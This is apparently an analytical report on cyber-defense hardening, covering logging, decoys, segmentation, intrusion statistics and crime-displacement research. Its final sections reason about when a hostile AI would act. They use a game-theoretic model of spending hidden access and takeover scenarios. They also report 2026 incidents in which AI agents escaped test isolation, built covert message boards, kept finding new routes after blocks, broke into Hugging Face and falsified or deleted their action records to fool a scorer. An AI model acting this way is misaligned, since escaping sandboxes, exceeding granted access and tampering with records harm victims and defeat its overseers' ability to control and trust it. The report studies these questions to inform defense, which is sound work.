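A central log store contains only the events that machines record and forward. The intruders at the large Polish plant turned off some of the firewall's logging. A routine software update may also stop a machine from forwarding its records. CISA therefore recommends testing regularly that events still arrive and trigger alerts. It also recommends comparing each machine's settings and installed software with what should be there, which can reveal changes that the logs missed.

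Reading logs is usually harder to pay for than storing them. Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* how their employer, Google, searches the logs of a network of tens of thousands of systems that can produce 250 billion events a day. A deliberately loose rule first picks out everything that resembles a particular attack. A machine-learning model then scores those events, and only the highest-scoring ones, a handful each day, become tickets for a person to investigate. The analysts' verdicts become training data for the model.

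Google developed this system partly because ordinary rules need constant revision. Momeni and colleagues give the example of an engineer who stops a false alarm by making a rule require one more detail. The rule still catches the attack the engineer had in mind but misses a version without that detail.

Google sets the score needed for a ticket according to how many tickets its analysts can investigate in a day, so staffing partly determines how quiet an intruder must be to escape notice. A small utility has far fewer analysts and would probably have to buy this kind of monitoring from someone else.

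### Controlling the way into operational technology

Segmentation removes most connections between an office network and the control systems. For those that must remain, CISA recommends a bastion host, a closely monitored machine that every administrator has to go through. Legitimate connections then all look alike, and an intruder has to use the same route or try one that the firewall blocks. CISA says that blocked attempts can indicate an intrusion, although some network management tools also cause them. A flat network, such as Littleton's before its rebuild, has no such boundary.

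The drawback is that engineers and equipment suppliers can no longer connect directly to the machines they maintain. An intruder with an engineer's login may still get through the bastion host. An intruder may also take over the device that enforces the boundary, as happened at the Polish wind and solar farms.

Segmentation failed in two other ways at the smaller Polish plant. The attackers got around its firewall through the shared mobile data network. Segmentation should also make attempts to cross it visible, as it did with their failed logins to the firewall, but apparently nobody acted on them.

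### Decoys that nobody should touch

A decoy is an account, file or directory entry with no legitimate use. The Australian guide calls decoys in a Windows directory "canaries". According to The Stack, administrators can deny every user permission to read a canary and, with the right auditing, record any attempt to read it. Security Boulevard's *Five Eyes Agencies Put Focus on Active Directory Threats* (2024) quotes the agencies as saying that this detects "the compromise itself" rather than the intruder's tools, and that analysts do not need to combine records from several logs.

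Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because they have almost no legitimate use that could be mistaken for an attack. The canary files that exposed DynoWiper at the large Polish plant were decoys. Storm-0558's signing key accidentally became something like a decoy once Microsoft revoked it.

The Australian guide covers 17 techniques for attacking a Windows directory. SecurityWeek reports that canaries, or decoys, can help detect three of them: Kerberoasting, a similar attack on accounts with a weaker login setting, and DCSync, in which the intruder imitates a domain controller and requests passwords from another one. Decoys work best against an intruder who collects everything in reach, since one who has researched a single account may never touch them. Copying the whole directory database from a disk snapshot probably would not trigger a decoy either, unless the intruder later tried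 to log in with a decoy account's password.

Decoys cost little compared with the other measures, but they have to look real, and someone has to respond when one raises an alert. Inventory and security scanners may read every entry in a directory, including decoys, and set off false alerts. Defenders can exempt the scanner's account, but an intruder who steals that account will then be exempt too.

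### Removing a route and watching it

Some of these measures make an intruder's method impossible, while others only record it. Several do both.

| Measure | What it takes away from the intruder | What it only makes easier to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting administrative tools | Programs that are not on the approved list | Misuse of the approved ones |
| Phishing-resistant login | Logging in with only a stolen password | Little |
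| Separate administrator accounts | Top-level passwords on ordinary machines | Administrators' accounts in the wrong place |
| Central logs | The ability to erase every copy of a record | Any activity that the machines log |
| Segmentation | Direct connections to control systems | Attempts to cross the boundary |
| Decoys | Nothing | Use of the decoy |

Blocking a route intruders could use works even when nobody is monitoring the system, as the changed passwords did at the Polish substations. Such measures are especially valuable to small organizations, which may not have anyone to read alerts on weekends.

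But defenders can't close a route they don't know about. Microsoft was unaware that a consumer key could open organizations' mailboxes, though the State Department still detected the intrusion through its log. The Board notes that Google records many of the tokens it issues in a database and can reject one that is not there. A similar check at Microsoft would have blocked Storm-0558's tokens even if no one had discovered the flaw, although it does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

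Monitoring also loses more than restrictions do when an intruder learns about it. A 120-character password is no easier to guess for someone who knows its length, but an alert rule loses much of its value if the intruder can read it and choose an action it does not cover. CISA therefore advises organizations to hide their monitoring settings and log attempts to read them. Monitoring is hardest to evade when it covers an action the intruder must take. Storm-0558 could choose which servers to connect from and which mailboxes to open, but it had to open a mailbox to read the mail.

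## What the cases and the detection figures show together

After Microsoft revoked the stolen signing key, Storm-0558 fell back on phishing. The table compares that reaction with how other attackers responded to a new or tighter defense.

| Defense | Attackers' next move | Quieter or louder | Cost to the attackers | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI takedown of the KV botnet | Volt Typhoon's botnet operators fought for days to recapture routers, and the group then relied more on Silent Train | Louder, then quieter | The botnet, and much work on new relays | Lumen |
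| PowerShell logging | Used the old version, tried to disable the scanner, or carried on as before | Mixed | Little where nobody read the logs | Companies that monitor customers' machines |
| Office macro block | Switched to other file types | Probably louder at first | Repeated retooling | Proofpoint |
| EDR on office computers and servers | BRICKSTORM's operators kept their malware on appliances | Quieter | Custom malware and at least one zero-day | Mandiant, and victims who searched old backups |
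| Investigation at one BRICKSTORM victim | Installed a version that stayed silent for months | Quieter | Months without use of that copy | Mandiant |
| EDR on computers that ransomware crews want to lock | Disabled it just before encrypting | Usually louder | Up to thousands of dollars for a tool | Victims, often too late |
| Changed passwords at Polish substations | Tried to break them and failed | Louder | Computers they could not wipe | CERT Polska, afterwards |
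| EDR at the large Polish plant | Altered the wiper and tried again | Louder | Failure on more than 100 machines | The EDR product |
| Revocation of Microsoft's signing key | Storm-0558 tried phishing and the old key | Louder | Access to almost any mailbox | Microsoft |

The Littleton intrusion, Salt Typhoon's breaches of telecommunications carriers, and Sandworm's attacks in Ukraine are left out because no published account of them describes attackers responding to a protection that defenders had added.

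In most cases where attackers became louder, a defense had just taken away something they were using or were about to use. The attackers who became quieter, such as BRICKSTORM's operators and Volt Typhoon, still had access to protect or another method available. Storm-0558, also an espionage group, seems to have had neither and became louder. Attackers who wanted secrecy therefore probably also needed a workable alternative to become quieter.

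Nine rows are too few to establish this, and some, such as the one on EDR and BRICKSTORM, rest on inferences about the attackers' motives. The table also has no row for attackers who gave up, since they leave little to observe.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that can see many victims at once. Some of them also publish yearly statistics, which cover far more intrusions but do not track individual attackers from year to year.

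### Dwell time and internal detection

The median dwell time of the intrusions Mandiant investigates fell from 101 days in 2017 to 16 in 2022 and 10 in 2023, according to CRN's *5 Big Takeaways From Mandiant’s 2024 Threat Report*. According to Kutscher, it rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025, when the median for espionage was 122. Even 14 days gives a skilled intruder plenty of time. Google Cloud, which owns Mandiant, says Mandiant's red teams achieve their objectives in five to seven days on average.

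Mandiant also records the share of intrusions that victims detect before anyone tells them. That share rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025, but it has been higher. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024* (2024) puts it at 6% in 2011, 62% at its peak in 2017 and 37% in 2022. The median dwell time in 2017 was still 101 days, so victims can evidently find most of their own intrusions and still take months to do it.

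The share of intrusions that victims detect themselves can also fall without victims getting worse at detection. Mandiant (2023) reported that outsiders alerted 55% of victims based in the Americas in 2022, up from 40% a year earlier. If the police or a security company start warning victims sooner, more cases count as externally detected, including some that the victims would have found a week later.

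Ransomware distorts dwell-time figures because the attackers announce themselves. In 2024, according to Google Cloud, the median was 5 days when the attackers told the victim, 26 when another outsider did and 10 when the victim found the intrusion. A larger share of ransomware cases therefore lowers the overall median even if nobody gets better at finding intruders. This probably explains part of the fall in median dwell time from 16 days to 10 in 2023. CRN reports that ransomware rose from 18% to 23% of Mandiant's cases that year, and that Mandiant considered this one of two main reasons for the fall, along with better internal detection.

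Mandiant has offered two explanations for the increase in 2025. Kutscher writes that it probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication, especially at evading defenses. The executive edition of the company's report attributes it to the number of cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. Under the second explanation, the increase could have occurred without attackers improving, because Mandiant investigated more of the patient ones.

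The report's explanation has more support. Mandiant says espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, up from 8%, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. But one group can account for many cases, so these figures don't show what share of cases each type of group caused.

A longer median dwell time can be a sign of better detection. When a company searches its old backups and finds that BRICKSTORM was there a year ago, a very long intrusion enters the data. Without that search, the intrusion would not have been counted and the median would have been lower.

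### The malware-free share

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) states that 82% of the company's detections in 2025 were malware-free, up from 51% in 2020. CrowdStrike's *Going Beyond Malware* (2019) gives a figure of 40% for 2018, but as a share of "cyberattacks", which may not be the same as detections. The series is therefore safer to read from 2020.

| Year | Median dwell time (Mandiant) | Intrusions victims detected themselves (Mandiant) | Malware-free share of detections (CrowdStrike) |
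|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 days | 37% | 71% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 46% | 75% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% | 79% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% | 82% |

CrowdStrike attributes the rise to attackers turning to stolen logins, built-in tools and trusted suppliers as defenses became more sophisticated. But the malware-free share can rise either because malware-free detections increase or because detections with malware decrease. Suppose there were 51 malware-free detections in 2020 for every 49 with malware. If the 49 had stayed constant, malware-free detections would have had to grow to about 223 to reach 82%, more than a fourfold increase. If the 51 had stayed constant, detections with malware would have had to fall to about 11. The same percentage could therefore reflect a wave of new intrusions or a collapse in the use or detection of malware.

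Between 2022 and 2025, dwell time fell slightly and internal detection by victims rose. If malware-free attacks were making intrusions harder to find in general, the opposite should have happened. The two companies have different customers, so this is only weak evidence against treating the malware-free share as a measure of stealth.

Many malware-free attackers also work quickly. CrowdStrike found that criminals took an average of 98 minutes to move from the first machine to others in 2021 and 29 minutes in 2025. An attacker who spreads to other machines within half an hour is unlikely to have spent weeks studying what the administrators normally do.

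### Built-in tools inside malware

Attackers also write malware that lives off the land by using Windows tools. In *Survivalism*, Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues from Oxford University and Cisco measured how common this is. They collected 31.8 million samples and obtained records of how about 16 million of them behaved in a test environment. They counted a sample if it used at least one legitimate program for a malicious purpose, even if that program, like PsExec, does not come with Windows.

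On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware samples used living-off-the-land tools, compared with 26.26% of samples that security companies and governments had linked to state groups and other advanced attackers. Using the same analysis, the researchers found such use in 2.05% of legitimate software samples.

The difference between state and ordinary malware fits the idea that attackers with more need for secrecy use built-in tools more. But the state samples came from published investigations, so they overrepresent malware that investigators considered worth writing about. The tool these samples used most was ping, which normally checks whether another computer responds, but they mostly used it to delay their next step. The study counts this as living off the land, but it has little in common with an intruder impersonating an administrator.

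The study also leaves out commands typed by people, as Barr-Smith and colleagues acknowledge, so it misses most of what Volt Typhoon did inside its victims' networks. It doesn't measure change over time either. It does report that the Turla group's 2018 malware used more built-in tools than its 2014 malware, but two programs from one group are weak evidence of a trend.

A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to a test of hardening. The researchers used six Windows tools to start a program that gave them remote control of a machine, and tried each tool against ten antivirus products. The products detected 4 of the 60 attempts. The researchers then told the vendors exactly what they had done. Nine months later, the products detected 25 of the same 60 attempts. But when the researchers disguised or replaced the remote-control program, 19 of those 25 succeeded again. Most of the improvement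 had come from recognizing that particular program, so an attacker could get around it with little effort and keep using the same Windows tool.

Some vendors told the researchers that stricter rules would cause too many false alarms, which is the base-rate problem again. The products have changed since then, and a company with EDR and a security team has more protection than the test machines had.

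### What the totals leave out

All of these statistics cover only intrusions or malware that somebody found, so an intruder who is still hidden doesn't affect Mandiant's median or CrowdStrike's share. If hardening made some attackers so stealthy that nobody found them, the statistics could improve as the problem got worse.

The yearly figures also come from companies that sell defenses. *Going Beyond Malware* follows its 40% figure with a list of recommended measures, several of which CrowdStrike sells. A rising malware-free share is a good argument for replacing antivirus software with a product that monitors behavior. This gives CrowdStrike a reason to feature the number prominently, though the number may still be correct. Mandiant, which sells investigations, has a similar interest in reporting long dwell times, although it also published figures for the years in which they fell.

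### Four explanations for the rise

Displacement, a selection effect, a change in the mix of attackers or a change in counting could have raised the malware-free share. Each explanation has some support, and they could all be true at once.

CrowdStrike's account implies displacement, and attackers do switch methods when something blocks them. In one intrusion it describes, a criminal group called Chatty Spider persuaded an employee of an American law firm to give it access through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. A firewall stopped the group from sending files out with a legitimate file-transfer program. Ten seconds later, the group opened Google Drive and used that instead. CrowdStrike's analysts caught the group before it finished copying the data.

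Phone calls may be a larger example of attackers changing methods in response to better defenses. Mandiant found that email phishing started 14% of intrusions in 2024 and 6% in 2025, while phone-based deception rose to 11%. Kutscher says attackers switched because automated email defenses had improved. A caller who talks a help desk into resetting a password needs no malware. This is hard for software to detect, but someone has to spend time on each victim, and an employee may become suspicious.

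However, the best-documented cases of displacement do little to explain the malware-free share, because the attackers adapted to a defense without moving from malware to built-in tools. Chatty Spider was using genuine programs both before and after the firewall stopped it. When Microsoft blocked macros, TA570 found other ways to deliver malware. BRICKSTORM was malware, and ransomware crews bring in extra tools to disable EDR.

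A selection effect can raise the share without any attacker changing. Suppose that a security company's customers face the same 1,000 attacks every year, 600 with malware and 400 without. The company's software blocks some of the malware automatically, and its analysts count only the attacks that get further. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Before the software improves | After |
|---|---|---|
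| Attacks with malware | 600 | 600 |
| Attacks without malware | 400 | 400 |
| Malware attacks the software blocks | 200 | 500 |
| Malware attacks the analysts count | 400 | 100 |
| Malware-free attacks the analysts count | 400 | 400 |
| Malware-free share | 50% | 80% |

In general,

malware-free share = q / (q + m × (1 − s))

where q is the number of attacks without malware, m the number with malware, and s the fraction of malware attacks that the software blocks before anyone counts them. As s approaches 1, the share approaches 100%, whatever the attackers do. In the example it rises by 30 points, about as much as CrowdStrike's did in five years. The customers are also better off, because 500 attacks now get past the software instead of 800.

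This could have happened at CrowdStrike only if its "detections" exclude malware that its software blocks at once. If they include it, the share in the example would stay at 40%. Red Canary's ranking works like the example, since it omits threats that other defenses prevented. The macro block may have had a related effect by driving out gangs that relied entirely on macros.

The share of malware-free intrusions would rise if groups that rarely use malware became more active. But an increase in espionage from 8% to 16% of intrusions would add at most 8 points, even if every spy avoided malware and every other attacker used it. That could explain the 3-point rise in CrowdStrike's share between 2024 and 2025, but not the 31-point rise since 2020.

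The mix of targets may matter more. CrowdStrike saw intrusions by attackers who deliberately target cloud systems rise by 37% in 2025, and linked 35% of cloud incidents to the misuse of valid accounts. An attacker who logs in to a cloud mailbox may never touch a computer where malware would be useful, as with Storm-0558. As companies move their data to the cloud, more attacks will avoid malware, even if attackers would still use it on an office computer. North Korean IT workers also need no malware to get in, because the employer gives them an account.

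A change in how detections are counted is the hardest explanation for outsiders to check. In 2025, CrowdStrike extended its threat-hunting service to records from other companies' products, which cover more than the customer's own computers. If detections from those records count toward the 82%, they would tend to raise it, because a suspicious login leaves no malicious file to find. The available records also limit what a company can count, as the PowerShell and Storm-0558 cases showed.

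Some displacement toward malware-free methods is likely, because stolen passwords and phone calls avoid defenses that look for malicious files. How much of the 31 points this displacement explains is unknown. CrowdStrike could narrow it down by publishing intrusions per customer alongside the percentages and reporting separately on groups it has tracked since 2020. If those groups had abandoned malware while the counting rules stayed the same, displacement would be the best explanation.

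### What criminologists found about displacement

Police and criminologists have faced the same problem for decades. If a town fits better locks on one housing estate, burglars may give up, go next door or learn to break windows. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Many evaluations looked for more than one form of displacement, which gave several hundred observations.

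Signs of displacement appeared in 26% of the observations, and signs of the opposite effect, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, appeared in 27%. Diffusion of benefits means that crime also falls among people or places the measure did not cover. Offenders may not know exactly where the new protection ends, or may decide the whole area is no longer worth the trouble.

| Type of displacement | Observations | Displacement found | Spillover benefit found |
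|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

*The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for American police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports displacement to a different method in 11 of 49 observations. This is one of the least studied forms of displacement and the nearest equivalent to an intruder giving up malware for built-in tools. The guide also covers 13 evaluations with enough data to compare displacement to another place with the prevention measure's overall effect. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction achieved.

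The percentages are rough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the evaluations were designed too weakly to support confident conclusions, and that a few reported displacement or spillover benefits without giving data. Reviewers recorded whether the evidence was consistent with displacement, a lower standard than showing that the measure caused it. Still, the review is good evidence against the belief that blocking a crime merely displaces it.

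### How far burglary resembles espionage

Burglars and hackers both weigh effort and risk against reward, so some research on burglary also applies to hacking. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. A criminal who scans the internet for one unpatched firewall may be similarly easy to discourage. Career offenders are more likely to look for new opportunities or learn new skills. State intruders are an extreme case of the career offender, because they are paid to persist and an agency can fund their training and tools.

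Attackers also differ in how easily they can switch targets. One who wants money can steal it from another victim, but a spy who wants a diplomat's travel plans has few other places to look. Storm-0558 went back to the same mailboxes with a different method after it lost the key. Spies with a fixed target are therefore probably more likely to change methods than targets. Volt Typhoon may have had more choice, since one small utility could serve its purposes about as well as another.

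Burglars tend to stay close to places and methods they know, which limits displacement. Distance matters far less online, and attackers can buy or copy methods they could not have developed themselves, as ransomware affiliates did with EDR killers and email gangs did with replacements for macros. Learning a new method still takes time, though, and even a determined offender may commit fewer crimes while learning it.

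Spillover benefits may also occur online, as may have happened at the Polish wind and solar farms when one device resisted the attack. That was probably because the attackers used automation, not because they feared being caught, so the same benefit might not occur when a person chooses targets by hand.

The most important difference between burglary and intrusion is how visible the crime is. Households usually notice burglaries, so researchers can count them before and after new locks are installed and compare the results with a similar area that did not get the locks. A company may never notice an intrusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that its figures may understate displacement because some offenders switch to crimes that are harder to detect. Hardening might cause this kind of displacement among intruders, so the 26% finding cannot be used to estimate how often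 they become stealthier.

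## Would hardened systems force an advanced AI to act early and visibly?

The attackers in the cases so far were human, but AI systems can also break into computers. Some did in 2026, apparently to achieve small goals such as passing a test. The greater worry is a hostile AI that works toward goals its developers never intended and hides this from them. Besides helping to keep such an AI out, hardening might force it to act before it was ready, so that people discovered its hostility while they could still stop it.

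That hope rests on five premises:

1. The AI needs computers, money or equipment that it does not already control.
2. Hardening closes the quiet routes to them.
3. The AI cannot wait indefinitely for a better opportunity.
4. People notice a hurried attempt.
5. They respond before it succeeds.

As an illustration, if each of the five premises had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all five would hold about a third of the time. Some failures would do no harm, such as when hardening permanently deters the AI from attacking. The dangerous failure is an AI that finds a quiet route the defenders missed.

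### Whether a powerful AI would risk a partial failure

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes an AI that has no need to hurry. In the scenario's worse ending, the leading AI builds its own factories and solar farms before it attacks. It then spreads biological weapons silently and triggers them only after they have reached almost everyone, so people have no failed early attempt to learn from.

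Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario lets the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. He argues that defenders would have advanced AI too. He expects them to win in the long run in computer security, because developers with good enough tools would find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He concedes that in the short term, an attacker who alone had an excellent bug finder would find many flaws.

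Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts. Part of his evidence is an AI-generated survey showing falling bug rates, which is thin support for such a large claim. His argument also requires that the hostile AI not control local security forces, not be able to hack every country's defenses at once, and not persuade people to stop defending themselves. He thinks defense is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead. Much of his disagreement with the scenario is therefore about how large the leading AI's advantage would be, which can't be inferred from cases of human intruders.

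His conclusion also differs from the hope that hardening would force an early attempt. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter a powerful AI from attacking at all. Defenses could lead an attacker to wait or to act early, depending on how they affect the value of waiting.

### Access that people have already granted

The premise that a hostile AI needs systems it does not control is more convincing for an AI in an isolated test environment than for one already deployed. Many companies use coding agents, AI systems that write programs and run commands on an employee's computer. If such an agent turned hostile, it would already have a valid account and tools the company itself had installed.

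Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of records from June 2026 and found that legitimate coding agents triggered rules written to catch intruders. Measured by the number of machines affected, rules about accessing stored credentials accounted for 56% of the hits that led to a block, and rules about running code for 29%. Many of the actions had an innocent explanation, such as automating a web browser.

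In one example, an agent tried to download Python from its official site using certutil, the Windows certificate tool, and Sophos' software blocked it. The agent tried several variations over about ten minutes, then switched to another built-in download tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos notes that changing tools after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

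Agents make the base-rate problem worse by adding legitimate records that look hostile. Sophos has already adjusted one detection rule, more than five years old, to reduce false alarms from agents. Such adjustments are reasonable, but a hostile agent could benefit from them. The security company Elastic describes the same difficulty on Apple computers. The agent is signed by its maker and runs all day, but the programs it starts can look like a serious attack.

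Sophos calls its data a first pass and does not report what share of agents triggered a rule, so the data show that the confusion occurs but not how common it is. Companies can also limit the confusion by giving agents separate accounts with few permissions. In one of Sophos' examples, someone had started the agent with an option that skips requests for permission. An agent confined to a single project would have to break out before it could do much damage elsewhere, which brings the first premise closer to being true.

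An agent may also obtain accounts that nobody gave it. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that, during its tests, the UK's AI Security Institute caught an agent creating fake online identities to get into secure systems.

### What agents did after defenders blocked them

The best-documented intrusion by AI agents took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet, but they used an internal service that supplied software packages as a message board, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organization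 that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

Agents in earlier runs had already misused the package service, so the incident shows how agents reacted to a new defense. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company took the compromised service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board in the rebuilt service and found another way onto the internet. These were new runs, but OpenAI says the research model had trained while the earlier board existed.

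Something similar happened on a German wiki, where agents had also been leaving each other messages. Fortune (2026) reports that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The researchers who studied the episode say the agents also tried to conceal themselves. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had shut the agents down.

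Agents in the ExploitGym tests also believed, wrongly, that OpenAI's automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers they had obtained improperly. METR found that they did extensive research on falsifying or deleting these records. They succeeded in some places in about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. This behavior is the closest AI evidence for the claim that attackers learn stealth from being monitored, although the agents were hiding from a scorer rather than from security staff. They also sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a service that OpenAI could inspect.

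These episodes are evidence against the premise that hardening closes the quiet routes, at least when defenders close them one at a time. The agents behaved like the human intruders who still had an alternative after a defense blocked them. The July attack also fits Buterin's short-term concession about bug finders, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and at Hugging Face. The attack does not test his long-run prediction, which assumes that developers have searched their own software equally well.

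### When hidden access is worth using

Whether an AI could wait without giving up too much depends partly on the value of hidden access. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice mathematically for states. A state with secret access to an opponent's computers can use it now for whatever is at stake, but doing so may expose the access and make it unavailable in a more important crisis later.

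The model has five quantities:

- s is what the intruder stands to gain by acting now.
- S is the chance that the access survives being used and still works in the next period.
- P is the chance that it survives the same period if nobody uses it.
- w is the discount factor, which makes next year's gains worth less than this year's.
- V is the value of holding the access.

If the intruder acts, they gain s now and keep a chance S of having the access next year, worth s + wSV in total. If they wait, they have only the access, worth wPV. Acting is therefore at least as good as waiting when

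s ≥ w × (P − S) × V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from exposure. It equals the extra chance of losing the access by using it, times what the access would be worth next year.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the stakes with a die. Each year the intruder rolls it, sees the number, and decides whether to act for that many points. The value of the access depends on the lowest roll on which the intruder would act:

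V = p × G / (1 − w × P + p × w × (P − S))

where p is the chance of rolling at least that number and G is the average roll when it happens. The intruder chooses the cutoff that makes V largest.

If w = 0.9, P = 0.9 and S = 0.3, a cutoff of 3 gives p = 2/3 and G = 4.5, so V is 3 / 0.55, or about 5.45. No other cutoff gives a higher value. The loss from exposure is 0.9 × 0.6 × 5.45, or about 2.95, so the intruder acts on a 3 or higher and waits on a 1 or 2. The table shows what happens when defenses change P or S.

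| Defense | P | S | Value of the access | Cost of exposure | Intruder acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.45 | 2.95 | 3 or more |
| Hidden access expires sooner | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.79 | 0.86 | Any roll |
| Any use exposes the access | 0.9 | 0 | 4.20 | 3.40 | 4 or more |
| Both | 0.5 | 0 | 3.60 | 1.62 | 2 or more |

Defenses that make hidden access expire, such as patching, changing passwords and rebuilding machines, push an intruder to act sooner because access saved for later may stop working. Better detection of use encourages the intruder to wait because each use is more likely to be caught. Either defense makes the access less valuable to the intruder. A defender who wants an early attempt that people will notice needs both, since expiry alone makes the attempt earlier but no more visible.

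The same reasoning applies to software flaws that defenders haven't found. Axelrod and Iliev predict that as more people search for flaws, an attacker who is saving one will use it sooner, because someone else is more likely to find it. If AI tools made defenders much better at finding flaws, as Buterin hopes, attacks could surge before they decline.

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several historical cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, depended on four zero-days, any of which might have been patched, and its makers used it when delaying Iran's nuclear program mattered most. The attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco is a better example of a hurried attempt. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but it contained mistakes that suggest haste, and the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. These cases illustrate the model but don't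 test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stakes and the chances of survival afterward.

### What the die leaves out

An ordinary die makes the best opportunity only six times as valuable as the worst. Axelrod and Iliev point out that rare events matter far more in international affairs, and suggest a die with faces worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the starting values of P and S, the intruder now waits for at least 16. If P falls to 0.5, the intruder acts on 4 or more. Expiring access still makes the intruder act sooner, but the intruder no longer takes every chance.

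In the extreme case, the intruder gains only by acting on a 6, so it never acts early, however quickly the access expires. Cutting P from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the chance that the access lasts until the first 6 from 67% to 29%. An AI that could gain only from a complete takeover would be in roughly this position. Hardening would protect people by removing opportunities for a takeover, but the AI might never make a premature attempt that anyone could notice.

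Failure can also harm the attacker beyond the loss of access. Suppose the attacker loses two points on every attempt and P is 0.5. An intruder who would otherwise have acted on any ordinary roll now waits for at least a 3. This is a numerical example of Buterin's deterrence, which can cancel the effect of expiring access.

The model has other limits that matter for applying it to AI:

- The range of possible stakes stays the same from year to year. If the AI is becoming more capable, or people are giving it more control, later opportunities may be better and waiting becomes more attractive.
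- It follows one means of access. An intruder who can easily find another has less reason to save the first, and OpenAI's agents needed about three days.
- It treats P and S as separate, but changing a password removes access whether or not anyone has used it. If S falls in proportion when P falls to 0.5, the intruder acts on 2 or more rather than on any roll.
- It has no defender who reacts. Axelrod and Iliev say that a fuller treatment would include both sides.

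The intruder's decision also depends on what they believe P to be. A company that quietly rebuilds its servers every month removes hidden access, but this doesn't push intruders to act sooner unless they learn of the schedule. Unused access also usually needs some upkeep. Volt Typhoon, for example, kept returning for fresh passwords, and a defender who detects such visits lowers P as well as S.

Even states do not always act at the best time under the model. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China wasted a valuable means of pressure in 2010, when it halted exports of rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Importing countries then invested in other sources, so China could not use the same threat again. An AI might also misjudge when to act, but defenders can't rely on that.

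### How an AI's position differs from a state's

A state agency can wait for years because it outlasts its staff and its tools. An AI model may not have that time. Its developer can replace it or retrain it until its goals are different, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For a model that expects to be replaced, hidden access has a low P even if no defender ever finds it. The model also has less to lose if it is caught, since it would soon stop running anyway. Both make an early attempt more likely. This is the best reason to think an AI would be less patient than Volt Typhoon, and it has little to do with how hardened the victims' systems are.

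The pressure to act early weakens if the AI expects its successors to share its goals. It could then leave access for them to use, much as an agency passes an operation on to new staff. Goals could conceivably carry over to some extent if developers use each model to help build the next, but none of the 2026 incidents establishes that they do.

A hostile AI that runs many copies of itself can search for many routes at once, and losing one copy does not end the operation. METR found agents taking part in experiments that risked failure on their own task to gather information for the group. But any copy can make a mistake that exposes the others, so the risk of discovery grows with the number of copies, just as it grows with the number of actions an intruder takes. This favors a hostile AI that uses few copies, although each extra copy may add little risk because copies of one model tend to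 make similar choices.

Speed mainly affects whether people can respond in time. In a report on AI and security, Sophos (2026) argues that AI has changed the pace of intrusions more than their basic steps. Attackers still have to get in, move between machines and send data out through channels that defenders can observe. Sophos sells that kind of monitoring, but the Hugging Face attack supports its claim, since the agents took all of those steps. Working faster shortens the time between the first alert and the damage, but it does not reduce the number of actions that might draw attention.

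An AI's developer usually keeps a record of what its agents did and, for some models, of the reasoning they wrote out before acting. This gives defenders an advantage they lack against a foreign state. Defenders in Littleton, for example, could not read Volt Typhoon's internal notes. The advantage disappears if a model copies itself to computers the developer does not control, and it shrinks if agents learn to falsify their records.

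### Who noticed the agents, and when

Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 had very different outcomes.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| First to detect it | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, on 11 August |
| How | AI-assisted sorting of security alerts | A review of its own models' activity |
| When the victim knew | Within days | 10 September, when OpenAI sent an email |
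| Public disclosure | 16 July | Late September |

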